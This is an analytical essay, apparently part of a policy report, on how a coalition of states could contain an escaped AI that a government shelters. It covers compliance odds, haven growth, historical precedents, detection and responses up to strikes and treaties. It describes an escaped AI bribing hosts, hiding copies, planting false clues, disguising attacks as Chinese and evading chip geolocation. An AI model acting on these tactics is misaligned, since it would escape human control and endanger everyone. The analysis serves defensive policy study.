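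Hirshleifer also concluded, more surprisingly, that people neglect weakest-link tasks less than ordinary ones, because nobody can leave their own part to others. People neglect best-effort tasks most, since everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people who took turns to contribute, and the results strongly supported it.

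This result is less reassuring when applied to havens. In such an experiment, the weak link keeps what it would have contributed but loses the shared benefit. A state that shelters an AI may lose the shared benefit too, but the AI rewards it for providing shelter. The state can also keep its choice secret, which is hard for a participant taking turns in a laboratory.

The outlook for defence is better than the theory implies. Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that one country may provide a best-effort good alone if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost, as Americans did with polio vaccines. The United States or China would have ample reason to build defences against an escaped AI alone.

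### The odds that everyone complies

The United Nations has 193 members. If each complies with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 0.14. That figure applies to erasing every copy of the AI, because almost any state can store a copy on a disk. If only the 30 states with the most compute matter, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, which is a better estimate for denying the AI large numbers of chips.

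For a 90 percent chance that all 193 states comply, each must comply with probability 0.9995. Unanimity also becomes less likely over time. If each state has a 0.99 chance of complying in a given year, independent of earlier years, the chance that all 30 states comply for five years is only 0.22.

These sums treat each government's decision like a separate toss of a coin, which is wrong in two opposite ways.

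Governments react to the same news, which makes complete success more likely but failure much worse. If the AI does something terrifying, nearly all of them will become more careful, and if it seems harmless for a few years, nearly all will relax. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the AI looks frightening and each state complies with probability 0.999, and a 10 percent chance that it looks harmless and each state complies with probability 0.909. The average probability of compliance is 0.99, but the chance that all 193 states comply is 74 percent, compared with 14 percent if each state decided independently with probability 0.99. If the AI looks harmless, however, about 18 states would defect at once.

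An AI looking for a host has the opposite effect, because one government's refusal makes another's acceptance more likely. If one government turns it down, the AI tries the next, and it can raise its offer as fewer options remain. In the worst case, no two states ever defect together, so their individual chances of defecting add up. If 30 states each have a 1 percent chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects is 30 percent. The chance of full compliance is therefore 70 percent, slightly below the 74 percent for independent states. With 193 states at the same 1 percent chance each, it can fall to zero.

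A coalition that needs only the 30 states can therefore do fairly well even against an AI that tries one state after another, but a coalition that needs all 193 can't rely on holding together. The 0.99 figure is invented, though, and no one has a good way to estimate it.

### When every government means well

A state may shelter an AI because it has honestly misjudged the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for the group, but each must estimate whether the step is a good idea, and the most optimistic estimate decides whether it happens.

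Suppose the step has a true value V, which is negative, and each of N members sees V plus a random error. If F gives the probability that an error falls below a given size, one member wrongly thinks the step worthwhile with probability 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If the step is bad by one standard deviation of the error in members' estimates, and those errors follow a bell curve, each member has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about half with four members and over 99 percent with 30.

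Compliance follows the same formula, with a smaller chance of error. A government that complies with probability 0.99 would have to misjudge the danger by 2.3 standard deviations before it took the AI in. With 193 governments judging separately, there is still an 86 percent chance that at least one of them will.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when a task needs everyone's cooperation and any one member can spoil it. In an example Bostrom and colleagues take from Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld would release the god Baldr only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. A state that sheltered an escaped AI would both start something dangerous and spoil the attempt to erase every copy.

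They propose that each member ask what it should believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic. In one version of their model, a member should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when two could act, or 1 when four could. The members could also vote and respect the result. Either method might help a cautious government that had received an offer, provided it knew how many others had received one, but an AI would have strong reason to hide that number. Neither method would restrain a ruler who expected to lose power and didn't care about the common good.

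A state seems to have good reason to go along with a coalition that wants to shut down an escaped AI, even though lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when others with access to them had not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasises this admission. A government that sheltered an AI might likewise be right that it was harmless. But if the coalition shut down a harmless AI by mistake, it could restart the AI from a stored copy, whereas if the host were wrong, the harm might be irreversible.

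### How large must a haven be?

If erasure fails, the question becomes whether the surviving AI can outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the haven starts with 1 percent of the coalition's capacity, meaning chips and the efficiency of the software running on them. If the haven doubles its capacity every h months and the coalition every c months, the haven catches up after

log₂(100) ÷ (1/h − 1/c) months

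With h = 3 and c = 6, that is 6.64 ÷ ⅙, or about 40 months.

| Haven's starting capacity, as a share of the coalition's | Haven doubles every | Coalition doubles every | Haven catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 months | 6 months | 40 months |
| 1% | 4 months | 6 months | 80 months |
| 1% | 5 months | 6 months | almost 17 years |
| 1% | 6 months | 6 months | Never |
| 1% | 6 months | Stops growing | 40 months |
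| 0.07% | 3 months | 6 months | 63 months |
| 10% | 3 months | 6 months | 20 months |

*The 0.07 percent row is roughly the earlier cluster of 10,000 chips, compared with a world total of 15 million.*

The haven's starting size matters less than its growth rate. Shrinking the haven from 1 percent to 0.07 percent gains the coalition less than two years, but lengthening its doubling time from three months to five gains 13 years. The fifth row shows a problem with trying to stop AI development worldwide. If the coalition paused while the haven kept growing at the coalition's old pace, the haven would catch up in the same 40 months.

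A haven probably couldn't keep doubling every three months for 40 months by adding chips. It would have to grow 10,000-fold, from 150,000 chips, about 1 percent of the world total, to 1.5 billion. At 1.5 kilowatts each, those chips would need roughly two-thirds of the electricity the world now generates. Most of the growth would have to come from better software.

That is conceivable, because software improvements are easy to copy and an AI could work on them day and night. But the coalition's researchers would have their own AI systems and a hundred times as much hardware for experiments, so they would probably find many of the same improvements. If the haven kept its faster pace for only one year, it would rise from 1 percent of the coalition's capacity to 4 percent and stay there.

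The model leaves out several things that could matter more than the growth rates. An AI might be able to design a pathogen long before it caught up with anyone, in which case the race would not matter. The host would want some of the chips for itself. During those 40 months, the coalition could bomb the data centre, cut off its supplies, or break up.

A defecting great power would be harder to stop than a small haven. China, with about a tenth of the world's compute, would start at the level the small haven reaches after 20 months. If the United States defected, the coalition would be behind from the start, because the United States has more compute than all other countries combined. The coalition's main asset against a small haven is time, and it would have little or none against the United States. Both China and the United States also have nuclear weapons and could veto sanctions in the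 Security Council.

### How one defection leads to others

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all cooperated. Barrett (1999) calls this fatal to cooperation when states play only once and have no authority above them. In a stag hunt, the structure of the earlier model of two rival hosts, a state prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the others to do so. Containment is a prisoner's dilemma if most governments think hosting the AI would probably be profitable, and a stag hunt if they think the AI would probably destroy them.

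Cooperation can still fail in a stag hunt. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that a weakest-link task can have several stable outcomes even when the players are alike. The outcome depends on what the players expect of one another, so a single defection can do damage by changing those expectations.

Sociologists use threshold models to explain how riots grow, and the same idea works for states. Suppose that, of ten governments, the first will defect whatever happens, the second once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten defect. If the second government instead waits for two defectors, only the first defects. The two groups are almost identical, and an observer who knew only the average attitude could not have predicted in which one cooperation would collapse.

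A real government might follow the first defector because it feared falling behind or resented the burden of obeying rules that no longer worked. It might also grow less cautious as its lead shrank. Shulman told Patel that a country a year or two ahead in AI can put off building robot armies that might later overthrow it, but may take the risk once its rivals are close. A haven's growth alone could shrink the coalition's lead and make its members less cautious.

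Success can encourage defection too. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes an agreement to limit fishing for Atlantic tuna. The better the members protect the fish, the more an outsider can catch. Containment has the same flaw. Shelter becomes more valuable to the AI as other shelters disappear, so the last government to hold out against its offers would receive the best one.

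Cooperation can also spread. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had ratified it. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more expensive. From 1990 it also compensated poorer members for the cost of complying. Every country eventually joined. Barrett credits the treaty's design with turning a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which countries wanted to join if the others did.

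Fear of the AI might have some of the same effect as a treaty. Hirshleifer thought disasters bring out unusual unselfishness because a community's survival can then depend on each person doing their duty, which makes it a weakest-link task. Shulman considers it obvious that the United States, the European Union, Russia and China all have an interest in preventing AI from overthrowing every human government, but he worries that distrust of one another will keep them from acting on it.

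Fear can unite governments only if they feel it at about the same time, before any of them has made a deal with the AI. An AI that wanted a host would try to look useful and safe. The coalition would have a much better chance if the AI frightened people by accident, or somebody exposed it early, than if the first evidence of danger came from a data centre that a government was already protecting.

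### Smallpox, where every country had to succeed

Governments have completed one weakest-link task of this size, the eradication of smallpox. The disease still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967, when the intensified campaign against it began. As long as it survived in any country, all the others had to keep vaccinating. The campaign eliminated the last natural cases in 1977.

International aid for the campaign to eradicate smallpox came to $98 million, and the world gained about $1.35 billion a year from the result. The United States alone gained $150 million a year, so it could have provided all the aid and recovered the money in eight months. Yet voluntary contributions only trickled in, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. The countries that still had smallpox paid most of the cost of eliminating it. The campaign came close to failing, and may have succeeded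 in Sudan only because of a break in the civil war there.

Before smallpox was eradicated, attempts to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed. The yellow fever campaign ended after researchers found that monkeys carried the virus, so it could return to people even if no person had it. Smallpox had no animal host from which it could return. An escaped AI would be more like yellow fever in this respect, since someone could restart it from a copy on a forgotten disk years after the last known copy had stopped running.

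The last country's incentives also differ between smallpox and an escaped AI. The last government with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because doing so would end the disease everywhere and let the country stop vaccinating. The last country able to host an escaped AI would also have a shared benefit to protect, but it would have a very generous private offer from the AI as well.

Even though smallpox has been eradicated, one American and one Russian laboratory still keep official stocks of the virus, and several countries have stockpiled vaccine in case somebody releases the virus. If governments treated an escaped AI the same way, some would want to keep its weights for research.

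### The banned gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol is the other test, and in this case somebody cheated. Manufacturers made insulating foam with CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. Countries had agreed to end its production by 2010, and they reported that they had. But from about 2013, the amount in the atmosphere fell more slowly than it should have.

Scientists published the discovery in May 2018. According to NOAA (2021), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, two networks with 13 remote stations measured the gas around the world, which gave the total emissions. Two stations in eastern Asia also picked up plumes of polluted air, which researchers traced to their source using wind data. Much of the increase came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

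Working undercover, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, obtained evidence that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. According to the EIA, small foam makers had secretly gone back to the banned gas because the legal substitute had become expensive just as new building standards came in.

Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, describes how other governments reacted at a meeting that July. Samoa's delegate said that if big producers were not complying, small islands' efforts would "be wasted". Japan said it might find it difficult to keep paying into the fund that helps poorer countries comply. Reactions like these are how one defection starts to lead to others, but none of these governments defected, probably because China changed course within months.

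At that meeting China had called EIA's report baseless, but by November it was admitting its monitoring system was "extremely weak". Inspectors visited 1,172 companies that autumn. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which is China's own account, lists three secret factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop. China also posted inspectors at all 16 plants that produced the main raw material as a by-product. This was sensible because 16 plants are much easier to watch than thousands of foam makers.

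| | World emissions of CFC-11, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| The years of cheating, from 2014 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

*From NOAA's estimates. The world figures have a margin of error of 10 in either direction.*

Enforcement probably caused much of the fall in emissions, though *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) says only "perhaps". Inspectors found only about 43 tonnes of finished gas at the factories, whereas excess emissions had been around 13,000 tonnes a year. EIA says the sites China found could not account for the production. Other producers presumably stopped when they saw the inspections. NOAA attributes about 60 percent of the worldwide fall to eastern China, and nobody has located the rest because the monitoring stations don't cover enough of the world.

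Protecting the ozone layer depends on the total effort of all states, so cheating in two Chinese provinces could delay its recovery but not prevent it. The same cheating would have defeated an attempt to eliminate CFC-11 completely. China was also closer to an unwitting host than a sponsor. A few small companies profited from the cheating, while the government risked its reputation and had little to lose by closing them down.

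The companies were exposed because the gas drifted to instruments in other countries. An AI in a data centre releases heat, but so would any other use of the same chips. Even with the gas in the air, five years passed between the first excess emissions and the public discovery. A haven that doubled every three months would have caught up in only 40 months.

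## What could other states do about a haven?

Foreign governments would have to find a haven before they could pay, threaten or attack it. Their evidence would come mainly from electricity use, chip records, network traffic and informants.

### Finding the host

Electricity use is easy to measure but hard to interpret. The 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would not stand out in the load of a large commercial site. The daily pattern might reveal more, because demand for a commercial chatbot falls when its users are asleep, while an AI working for itself has no reason to slow down at night. But training runs also draw power steadily, and the host's own power company has the meter readings.

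Chipmakers and dealers know the serial numbers of the chips they have sold, though not always where the chips went next. One proposal is to make each chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

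c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A host could avoid the test by disconnecting its chips from the internet. The seller would then know only that they had gone silent, as broken chips do.

Investigators would learn little from the cluster's traffic. If each of its 625 copies writes 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, together they produce 25 megabytes a second, which an ordinary business connection can carry. Investigators would do better to trace an intrusion back from the victim to the computer that controlled it, but they might find only a rented server in a third country.

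Human informants are probably the best source of intelligence about a haven. An Iranian exile group exposed the nuclear plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it to inspectors. If 200 people know what is really running in a data centre, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling a foreign government in a given year, the chance that nobody does so that year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance is 82 percent. A careful host would therefore tell most of its technicians that they were running a national research model, and the AI could help it look for spies.

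Even good evidence leaves room for denial. Suppose one of 200 large data centres is hiding the AI, and a certain clue turns up nine times in ten at the guilty site but also at one innocent site in 20. The clue will turn up at about ten innocent data centres, so a site where it is found has only an 8 percent chance of being the one hiding the AI. A second independent clue of the same quality raises this to 62 percent, and a third to 97 percent. Collecting three clues takes time, and the AI could plant false ones at an innocent data centre. The host state could meanwhile offer to discuss inspections and then argue about the terms. Many governments also remember that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

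### RAND's exercises

Acting before the evidence is available could be as harmful as waiting for it. RAND, an American research institute, explored this problem in a 2025 exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran the exercise four times, for two hours each time, with 11 to 14 people playing the US president's senior national security advisers.

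The players first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking control of factories.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and thought the United States should respond forcefully enough to stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If an escaped AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. They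 also found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against the AI, and the report lists a back channel to Beijing among the preparations players wanted. Some also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications by then, so the two governments would need another way to talk.

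Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. Nobody played China, and no state sheltered the AI in the scenario. The exercises are therefore better evidence of how Americans might reason in the first days of a crisis than of what governments would do about a haven. They do suggest that an escaped AI could gain a lot by making its attacks look Chinese. If China were sheltering the AI, the players would face an even harder problem, because they would need help from the government they were accusing.

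### Paying a state to refuse

The mildest measure is to reward states for turning the AI down. In the earlier model of a state deciding whether to accept, an expected penalty of 14 made refusal the better choice whatever a rival did. A payment of 14 for refusing would have the same effect. But the coalition would have to pay a reward that worked, whereas it would never have to carry out a threat that worked. If 30 states could host the AI, the coalition would have to pay all of them or only those that reported an offer, and the second policy would encourage false reports.

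Sharing the benefits of AI would probably be a better use of the money, because it would give states less reason to want the escaped AI. Suppose cheap access to good AI halved both what a host would gain and what a state would lose by falling behind. A state in the model would then accept only if it thought the chance of a rival accepting was above 0.79, up from 0.62. Sharing would require a leading power willing to give up part of its lead before any crisis.

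American policy is moving the other way. On 20 November President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforces this, an escaped AI will have fewer data centres to run in, but the countries that lose them will have more reason to consider its offer.

### An amnesty for the host

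A government that has accepted the AI may regret it and need a way out. Other states could promise not to punish a host that hands over the weights, opens its data centres to inspectors and discloses everything it knows about copies elsewhere.

A host that accepted an amnesty would have to give up its protection first and trust the coalition's promise afterwards. This is the commitment problem again, but here the coalition is the side that grows stronger. An adviser who recommended the amnesty would have to explain how it differed from the deals Libya and Ukraine made. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. North Korea has cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders,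 and Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

South Africa is a more encouraging precedent. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, announced this in 1993 and let inspectors compare its production records with the remaining uranium. Inspectors couldn't check for hidden copies of an AI's weights this way, because copying them uses up no material. The coalition could be sure only of getting the chips, though the host's knowledge of the AI's accounts, suppliers and other contacts might be more useful.

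An amnesty also needs a deadline. Without one, a state could use the AI's technology for a year or two and then claim the amnesty. The AI would also know about the offer, so it would have a strong reason to find a second host before the first one accepted.

### Cutting the host off

Sanctions would probably come next, but judging by their record, they would often fail, and even successful ones could take years to work. Meanwhile, the coalition could try to isolate the host's networks.

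Networks find one another by announcing routes, and a network becomes unreachable when nobody announces a route to it. Egypt's government took most of the country offline this way in January 2011, when it ordered internet providers to shut down during mass protests. A coalition could do something similar from outside if every foreign network refused to carry the host state's routes.

Whether other states could cut off the host's internet access would depend largely on its geography. Tonga lost nearly all its internet access in January 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke its only international cable, and repairs took about five weeks. North Korea's known links run through China and Russia, so those two countries could cut it off but the United States could not. Malaysia has many cables and several neighbours, and a large share of the region's traffic passes through nearby Singapore. Isolating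 Malaysia would require many companies to cooperate and would seriously harm countries that had nothing to do with the AI.

A host determined to keep the AI online would need very little bandwidth. A few dozen satellite terminals could carry the 25 megabytes a second in the example, unless their operator noticed and disabled them. Couriers could also carry data across a border on disks. Even without any foreign connection, the AI could keep designing weapons or running factories for the host. Isolation would therefore do more to protect the rest of the world from hacking than to weaken the haven.

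### Sabotage and air strikes

Several governments have used force to stop a hostile state from getting nuclear weapons. The results varied, largely with what the targeted state had left afterwards.

| Attack | What it destroyed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | The reactor, before it began operating | Iraq's scientists, who worked on a larger secret programme |
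| Israeli air strike on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | The reactor, also before it began operating | No known attempt to rebuild it |
| Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran, about 2009–2010 | Perhaps 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz | The other machines, and the ability to replace the broken ones |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Much of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium | About 440 kg of highly enriched uranium that inspectors could no longer locate |

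Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. The machines at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a USB drive. It searched for particular Siemens controllers and changed the speed of the centrifuges they were running until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It spread well beyond its target and infected about 100,000 computers before security researchers worked out what it was for. Iran soon replaced the broken centrifuges and kept expanding its enrichment program.

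A Stuxnet-style attack on a data centre might target the cooling or the power supply, or corrupt the software on the chips. It would require detailed knowledge of the equipment, probably an insider, and months of preparation. Chips also switch themselves off before they overheat, so a cooling failure would stop them without destroying them. The larger difficulty is that the attack would have to deceive an AI watching its own machines, rather than human operators as Stuxnet did. Sabotage looks most useful for delaying a training run by a few weeks while the coalition takes other measures.

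Air strikes do more damage but have many of the same limits. In June 2025, after nine days of Israeli attacks on Iran, American aircraft dropped 14 bombs weighing about 13.6 tonnes each on two enrichment plants, one of them under a mountain. American estimates of how long this delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to around two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so outsiders knew less about the programme than before. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

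Data centres are much easier to hit than a plant under a mountain. In March 2026, during the new war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Some of Amazon's cloud services failed, and the company advised customers to move their work to other regions. A sensible escaped AI would already have spread its work across regions, so striking one haven's data centres might not stop it.

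The host could also spread out its chips. Suppose it splits the 1,250 servers from the example across 50 buildings, and the coalition has a 0.8 probability of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten buildings survive, with enough servers for 125 copies of the AI. The chance that the coalition destroys all 50 is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000.

Scattering its chips would help a haven survive bombing, but the AI could then no longer train well, and the haven would grow more slowly. A haven that kept its chips together could lose everything except its stored copies in one night. The threat of bombing might therefore be more useful than the bombing itself, because it gives the coalition a way to slow a haven that it can't eliminate.

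### When the host has nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and if one of them hosted an escaped AI, it could respond to bombing by destroying cities. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, responded to the American strikes of June 2025 by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. In 1994 the United States prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but didn't carry them out, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites since.

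A strike makes sense only if

rL > sW

where r is how much the strike reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, L is the loss from that catastrophe, s is the chance that the host retaliates with nuclear weapons, and W is the loss from the war that follows. Suppose the strike would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent, because some copies would survive, and nuclear war would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The strike is then worth the risk only if the chance of retaliation is below 20 percent. Against a host without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, s is close to zero. Every copy stored abroad makes r smaller and the case for a strike weaker.

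The risk of retaliation might also be higher than the attackers expected. The host's generals couldn't be sure whether incoming aircraft were heading for a data centre or for their missiles, and might fire the missiles rather than lose them. If the AI helped run the country's air defences, it could influence what the generals saw on their screens.

The coalition would probably have to depend on the host's allies and trading partners to put pressure on it. If the host were North Korea, a Chinese threat to cut off trade and oil would be more believable than an American threat of war, because China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and supplies much of its oil. Nobody could put comparable pressure on the United States, Russia or China if one of them were the host.

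### What the United States could do alone

A weaker haven could still become an emergency if the AI spread from it to the rest of the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three responses to an AI that has spread globally, can survive without people to maintain its hardware and threatens humanity. These responses might work worldwide, and the United States could perhaps carry them out quickly without other countries' agreement.

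The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground creates a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth, and nobody can know what would happen to real data centres without trying it. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The pulses would also cut off the power and communications people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

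Three or four explosions would be enough for a country the size of Malaysia, but each would also create a weaker pulse over perhaps a million square kilometres, including Singapore. Vermeer thinks cutting the electricity to a data centre would probably be better when the target is known. A government can easily do that on its own territory, but doing it in a haven would take sabotage or an air strike.

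His second option is to shut down the internet, which has no master switch. The United States could try to disable the root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters there. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Withdrawing the main routes would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them foreign. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Disabling only the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic but leave private links and satellites working. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without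 the internet.

The third option is to release another AI. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the escaped AI needs. The other would find and delete the escaped AI. Nobody has shown that either would work against a sophisticated opponent, and a program designed to spread through the world's computers could itself get out of control.

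Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and make joint plans before a crisis. His assumptions are demanding, and he deliberately leaves out negotiation and local measures, so the paper doesn't show that a haven would be unstoppable. It suggests that a coalition should act while the AI still depends on a few identifiable buildings, because once it has spread, the remaining options could do more harm to people than to the AI.

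### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A threat made before any state has taken the AI in might work better than force used afterwards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose such a threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to get far ahead in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the state holds back because it expects this. The rivals have reason to act whether the state would control its new AI or lose control of it, because either outcome could threaten their survival.

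"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes measures states could take against a rival's AI projects. These escalate from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally to attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers already deter each other in roughly this way. To make the situation more stable, they want governments to agree in advance on how they would respond, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspections.

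Karl Mueller, Michael Mazarr and Iskander Rehman of RAND objected that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a country that hasn't attacked anyone. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold emphasised that it is hard to see a rival's progress, so governments might miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one.

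Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have defended the proposal as the best option available. They argue that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, since a state may hold back even if it sees only a moderate chance that others will notice and act. This is reasonable for a large training project, which needs a lot of power and many staff, but less convincing for a haven that runs existing weights on chips it already owns.

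MAIM covers such a haven only partly, because its threat of sabotage is meant to stop a state from building a dangerous AI, and an escaped AI already exists. Rivals might still extend the threat to any state that gave such an AI the means to train a successor. The prospect of losing data centres would probably deter a secure ruler with a valuable technology industry, but not one who expected to lose power anyway. It might not deter the AI much either if the AI had copies elsewhere.

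### A treaty with rules for outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence until people knew how to develop it safely.

Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. They would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a registered facility, where inspectors could check its use. At the speed assumed earlier for the haven's chips, 16 of them would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would need three days. The limit would therefore make it very hard to train a successor in secret. But 16 chips can comfortably run one copy of the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, so somebody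 could still run a single copy without having to register the cluster.

Under the draft treaty, members would restrict non-members' access to chips. They could also take "protective actions" against any state, member or not, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would first have to try other methods, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, destroy them.

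Critics have attacked the idea of bombing data centres since 2023, when MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that states should be willing to do it even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers saw this as a call for violence. He answered that he meant force by governments under an international agreement, like the force behind any other law. That addresses the charge of lawlessness, but a nuclear-armed state outside the agreement could still retaliate, however many others had signed.

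MIRI itself concedes that better training methods could make the limits less effective, and that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.)

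The draft agreement would do more about a haven than MAIM would, mostly before an AI escaped. If inspectors already knew where nearly all the large clusters were, an AI would have few places to go, and a member state that took it in would soon have to explain what its chips were doing. Whether members could act against a non-member would depend largely on how they read the clause on protective actions. A host that let the AI design its successor would clearly be at risk of such action. One that only used the AI to run its economy or steal money might not be trying to build superintelligence, and members could argue for months about whether they had the right to act. Adding a sentence that names sheltering an escaped AI as grounds for action would remove most of that doubt.

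### What the United States and China have agreed

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced that they would also set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) adds that the next exchange in the dialogue was due by November.

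This is a start on the back channel that RAND's players wanted, but it isn't clear what either side would have to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche's point that if AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government has an obvious way to convince the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. RAND's players had the same problem in the first half of their exercise.

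Each government would also need its own companies to tell it about incidents before it could report them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then a shared threshold for when to tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

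Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Shortly before the meeting, China had objected to new American limits on remote access to advanced chips.

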